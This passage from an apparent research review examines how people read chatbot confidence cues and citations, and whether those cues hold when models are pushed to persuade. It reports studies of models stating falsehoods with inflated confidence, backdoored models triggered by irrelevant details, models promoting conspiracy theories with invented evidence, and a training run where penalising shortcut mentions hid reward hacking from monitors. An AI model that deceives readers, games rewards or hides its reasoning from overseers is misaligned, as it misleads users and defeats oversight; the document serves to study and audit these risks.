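The damage may be smaller with a real chatbot, because confidence was an unusually reliable guide in the ordinary rounds. In those rounds, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 96% of the time, far above the 70% to 85% typical of language models on factual questions. The confident errors were therefore the first that readers had seen, whereas users of a real chatbot, even a well-calibrated one, would already have seen some wrong answers at 80% confidence.

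People had reacted to human witnesses in much the same way. In the first experiment of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. As with the two witnesses to the car accident, the unsure witness became more credible than the confident one once a mistake came to light, this time about when a thief had left the victim's room. The unsure witness who made this mistake was also as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. Each version had only about a dozen readers, so the match in verdicts is rough, but it suggests that hedging can protect a speaker's credibility when an error comes to light.

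Someone who notices that a chatbot always overstates its confidence might simply learn to subtract a little. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Over 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's confidence in an answer about coloured dots, judged whether it was right and found out immediately. The AI was right half the time. Each person saw one of four kinds of confidence:

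| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for constant overconfidence or underconfidence almost perfectly. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for the reader's estimate $v$ that the AI is right, given its stated confidence $c$:

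$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the reader's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly the reader responds to its confidence. On average, people started with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65% and a stated 10% to mean about 29%. After each round, they adjusted both values based on how wrong their estimate had been. The rewriting method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* makes the same kind of correction automatically.

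These results support prioritizing discrimination over calibration in training, since readers can learn to correct a constant bias. But the task was unusually easy to learn. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and participants found out within seconds whether each answer was right, which chatbot users seldom do.

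Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI behaved the same way throughout their experiment, while Dhuliawala and colleagues' AI was reliable, then misleading, then reliable again. A chatbot's hedges may change just as abruptly when its developer retrains it. Existing users would then read the new hedges as they read the old ones, so a test should include both existing and new users.

A display can cause larger swings in trust without doing lasting harm. In *When Should I Trust This?*, people rated answers with a high-confidence label only slightly more accurate than answers with a low-confidence one (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5). When they learned whether the answer was right, average trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence label and by 0.41 after a low one. The larger drop may only mean that trust started higher after a high-confidence label, since other differences between the displays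 disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. In interviews for the same work, people imagined reacting more harshly. One said that a confident wrong answer would make them very angry and that they would probably stop using AI.

Repeated use can also change how people see their own abilities. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence and could stay there after they stopped using the AI. Telling people immediately whether each decision was correct weakened the effect. A test could detect a lasting shift by ending with a few questions that readers answer without the AI.

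### Readers who take the same cue differently

An average result can hide groups of readers for whom the wording fails. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers combined the results with the error rates of models they had told to express confidence in words:

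| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English. But the same people who took English hedges as warnings were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, a language in which speakers hedge routinely. A developer who translated a well-tested set of English hedges into Japanese would give readers a weaker warning than intended.

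The product in the last row covers only strongly worded answers, and 59% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers used weak wording, so it doesn't give the risk for Japanese answers as a whole. It is also accurate only if people rely on strong wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. The result for strong wording seems to conflict with Terranova and colleagues' finding that Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most confident phrases. But Terranova and colleagues asked a handful of people per language what the words conveyed, while Rathi and colleagues asked people whether they would act on them. A reader can think a phrase expresses only modest confidence and still rely on it, so a test in each language needs to measure both perceived confidence and reliance.

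Readers of the same language also interpret cues differently. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so there was nothing left to check. Even with a perfectly calibrated label of 85%, that reader would not be on guard for the 15% of answers that are wrong.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use the Copilot chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The students thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of an ingredient and planned a day out. Most knew that chatbots invent things and said they would check anything important. But in most cases, they were satisfied just to see that an answer had citations. One student who asked about the drawbacks of thyme assumed that a cited health-service page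 was reliable. Only after opening it did the student discover that the page was about talking to people in distress and used the word "thyme" as part of a mnemonic.

When these students did check an answer, they often searched the web, which was where they believed Copilot got its answers. If the search returns the page where the chatbot got the error, the reader becomes more certain of it. Researchers who let readers check freely should therefore record which pages the readers open and whether the chatbot used the same ones. Seymour and colleagues suggest a button that opens the user's question in a search engine, but they acknowledge that it would help only people who can recognise a good source.

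Many of the students also believed that Copilot would give the same answer if they repeated a question later, as long as its sources hadn't changed. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask twice, so they won't see when the answers disagree, which is one of the better signs that a model is unsure.

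## Checking whether the cues hold when a model is pushed to persuade

A chatbot that has learned to hedge its doubtful answers can also leave the hedges out. A company that uses it to sell a product can give it standing instructions to sound sure. Someone who wants to spread a rumour can ask it for a convincing article. Readers then see the same confident wording they have learned to trust.

Suppose a chatbot states 150 of its 200 answers flatly, and 90% of those are right. It hedges the other 50, and half of those are right. Readers who have learned this give a flat answer a 90% chance of being right and a hedged one 50%. A seller who removes the hedge from a doubtful answer raises readers' estimates by 40 points, which equals their cue use. If readers ignored the hedges, they would give every answer an 80% chance, and removing a hedge would gain the seller nothing. So the more the training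 gets readers to rely on hedges, the more a seller gains by removing them.

Readers could learn to discount the false confidence, as people did in the experiments with repeated rounds, but only if they found out which answers were wrong.

### Confident answers that the model rates as false

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested what happens to a model's confidence when it lies. With every answer, three open models gave two ratings from 0 to 1. "Belief" was how likely the answer was to be correct, and "commitment" was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Another model read the reasoning and the answer and flagged the deceptive ones. The table gives average commitment and belief for deceptive answers to one set of questions, on known facts and disinformation:

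| Instruction | Qwen (commitment, belief) | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a falsehood plainly | 0.35, 0.08 | 0.29, 0.06 | 0.34, 0.09 |
| Make the falsehood seem honest | 0.44, 0.08 | 0.52, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.09 |
| Also express maximum certainty | 0.70, 0.06 | 0.67, 0.05 | 0.59, 0.11 |

The instruction to express maximum certainty raised every model's commitment on all three question sets. Part of the rise comes from the models following the instruction, which asked for the highest confidence they could justify. The same instruction could also have raised the belief ratings, but average belief changed by at most 0.035.

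Commitment is the model's own rating, not a count of hedges in the text. It tracked how confident the answers sounded to people. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, and in 78% of pairs they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with higher commitment. The answers in each pair also differed in other ways, so confidence may not have caused the preference.

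Asking a model to be persuasive can inflate the confidence it expresses, even if it isn't asked to lie. When Asad and colleagues told Qwen to give correct answers as persuasively as possible, its commitment on the same questions rose by about 0.11, both in the answers flagged as deceptive and in the others. An even rise like this makes every answer sound surer but roughly preserves how the answers rank by confidence.

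Training can have a similar effect. The researchers trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which mentioned confidence. Among answers that were deceptive both before and after this training, the share with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on one set of questions and from 8% to 37% on another. Average belief hardly changed under neutral instructions.

An overseer can learn more by asking the model whether its answer is true than by reading how sure it sounds. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, low belief identified Qwen's deceptive answers with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on two sets of questions, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment. For GLM, the AUCs for belief were 0.72 and 0.83. The ratings mostly stayed low when the researchers showed a model its own answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Outsiders can use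 this check because it needs no access to the model's internals.

The check fails if training has taught the model to treat a falsehood as true. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, no confidence measure separated false answers from true ones much better than chance.

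### Whether readers notice

Faked confidence would matter less if people could see through deceptive answers. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can with 589 people. Each person rated 20 true or false statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), got feedback from an AI and could then revise the rating. Some people got only a verdict of true or false, while others also got an explanation. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

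Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than wrong verdicts alone did, so the explanations added to the deception. They also persuaded people more than honest ones did, though part of this difference may be because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move closer to it than to move away.

Danry and colleagues describe how an explanation can mislead with accurate details. An AI could cite lyophilization and chromatography to justify the false claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. Manufacturers use both processes, but there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions. A reader who looked up the terms would find they were real and might trust the explanation more.

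People found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion. But this protects them only against clumsy deception, because training a model for human approval can make its false arguments more consistent, as Wen and colleagues found with a small model.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, GPT-4 only argued against conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments both for and against them in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. The procedure was much the same, except that participants chose theories they were unsure about, so average belief began near the middle of the 0-to-100 scale and could move either way.

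The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the last used newer models with explicit permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Change in belief, model arguing for the theory | Change in belief, model arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
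| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. But debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

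People also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment), and said it gave them more new information. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the models that argued against the theories got slightly better ratings, so the preference for the misleading model is not stable.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. This doesn't prove that trust was the cause, but it fits the worry that deception works better on readers who have learned to trust a system.

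An immediate correction reversed the damage. After the first experiment, participants had another conversation that corrected the model's false claims, and their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, whoever sets up a misleading chatbot has no reason to correct its claims.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The accuracy instruction cut the misleading effect by roughly 60%, from 11.9 to 4.6 points, without significantly weakening the debunking. One reason is that GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

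The instruction also made GPT-4o less persuasive in the conversations where it did comply, which had 64% of the standard effect. If every conversation had been like these, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points, so weaker arguments account for more than half of the total reduction and failures to comply account for the rest.

Most of what remained was deception by selection. GPT-4o could still choose suggestive facts, leave out context and place true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. It made about as many checkable claims about the theory after the instruction as before (12.0 per conversation, compared with 12.6), and few of them were false. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 in the third.

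GPT-5.2 resisted even though it had no such instruction and was permitted to lie. When asked to promote a theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to mislead. But the result covers only one version of one model and well-known kinds of falsehood, and a request to sell an ordinary vacuum cleaner is less likely to trigger a refusal.

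An instruction also protects readers only if the people who control the chatbot leave it in place. Someone who wants to deceive readers can delete it in seconds, but undoing what a model learned in training takes far more effort.

### Penalising words instead of conduct

A developer might respond to misleading answers by penalising the wording that gives them away, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example, a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

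Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Shortcut-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. A developer who tracked only the terms would have thought the problem was more than half solved. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

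In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

The episode concerns reasoning text, not answers to readers, so it is only indirect evidence about hedges and links. But if a developer penalised phrases such as "I'm certain" in wrong answers, the model could similarly drop the phrases and state the same errors flatly, and readers trust flat statements about as much. Rewarding the match between confidence and correctness, as the Brier penalty does, is safer because removing a suspicious phrase then increases the reward only if the stated confidence also becomes more accurate.

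### Repeating the audit under pressure

An audit with default instructions can't show whether a chatbot's cues still match its reliability when it is told to persuade. The auditor should ask it the same questions again after telling it to sound authoritative, and again after telling it to recommend a particular product.

Cue validity alone can miss the damage. Suppose that under sales instructions the chatbot in the invented audit gives the same 200 answers but keeps only six of its 40 hedges:

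| Instructions | Right when hedged | Right when not hedged | Validity (points) | Wrong answers with a hedge | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 16 of 40 (40%) | 124 of 160 (77.5%) | −37.5 | 24 of 60 | 0.64 |
| Sell a product | 2 of 6 (33%) | 138 of 194 (71%) | −37.8 | 4 of 60 | 0.53 |

Hedges are as valid as before, because the few that remain still fall mostly on wrong answers. But they now mark only 4 of the 60 errors, and the AUC is close to chance. The auditor should compare the share of errors that carry a hedge before and after the model is pushed to persuade, and check whether the answers became less accurate.

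Pressure tests should also cover new subjects, because training for calibration carries over to them imperfectly. The developer should repeat the tests after every update to the model. The models with hidden triggers are a reason to vary irrelevant details too, such as the user's name, the greeting and the time of day. The versions that Asad and colleagues analysed were at least 90% accurate without the trigger and at most 60% accurate with it, so they would have done well in an audit that never included the trigger.

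### How well citations resist faking

A chatbot can easily fake confidence by leaving out hedges, because the omission leaves no trace. A reader who sees "Lake Baikal is 1,417 metres deep" can't tell whether the chatbot was sure or had been instructed to sound sure. Detecting the practice requires checking many answers against known facts, whereas anyone can check a citation in a single answer by opening the page and looking for the figure.

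Few readers will open the link, but they don't all have to. Suppose 10,000 people get the same false answer with a link that doesn't support it. If 1% open the link, about the rate for Google's AI Overviews, 100 people see the page, and any of them can report the mismatch. A journalist or an automatic checker can find it too. If the seller had removed a hedge instead, none of the 10,000 would have had a mismatch to find.

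A determined seller can still get around this by linking to a page the seller wrote, or to a respectable page that matches the topic without supporting the claim. The second kind of link seems to have misled physicians in the dermatology experiment. Quoting the exact sentence from the source beside the claim makes a mismatch easier to see, and a checker that the seller doesn't control could reject pages from the seller's own site.

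Citations are least effective at exposing answers that mislead by selecting which true facts to include. Every fact in a one-sided sales pitch can have a sound source, just as GPT-4o could promote a false theory with mostly accurate claims. To find what an answer left out, a reader or checker has to search for evidence against its conclusion as well as open the links it provides.
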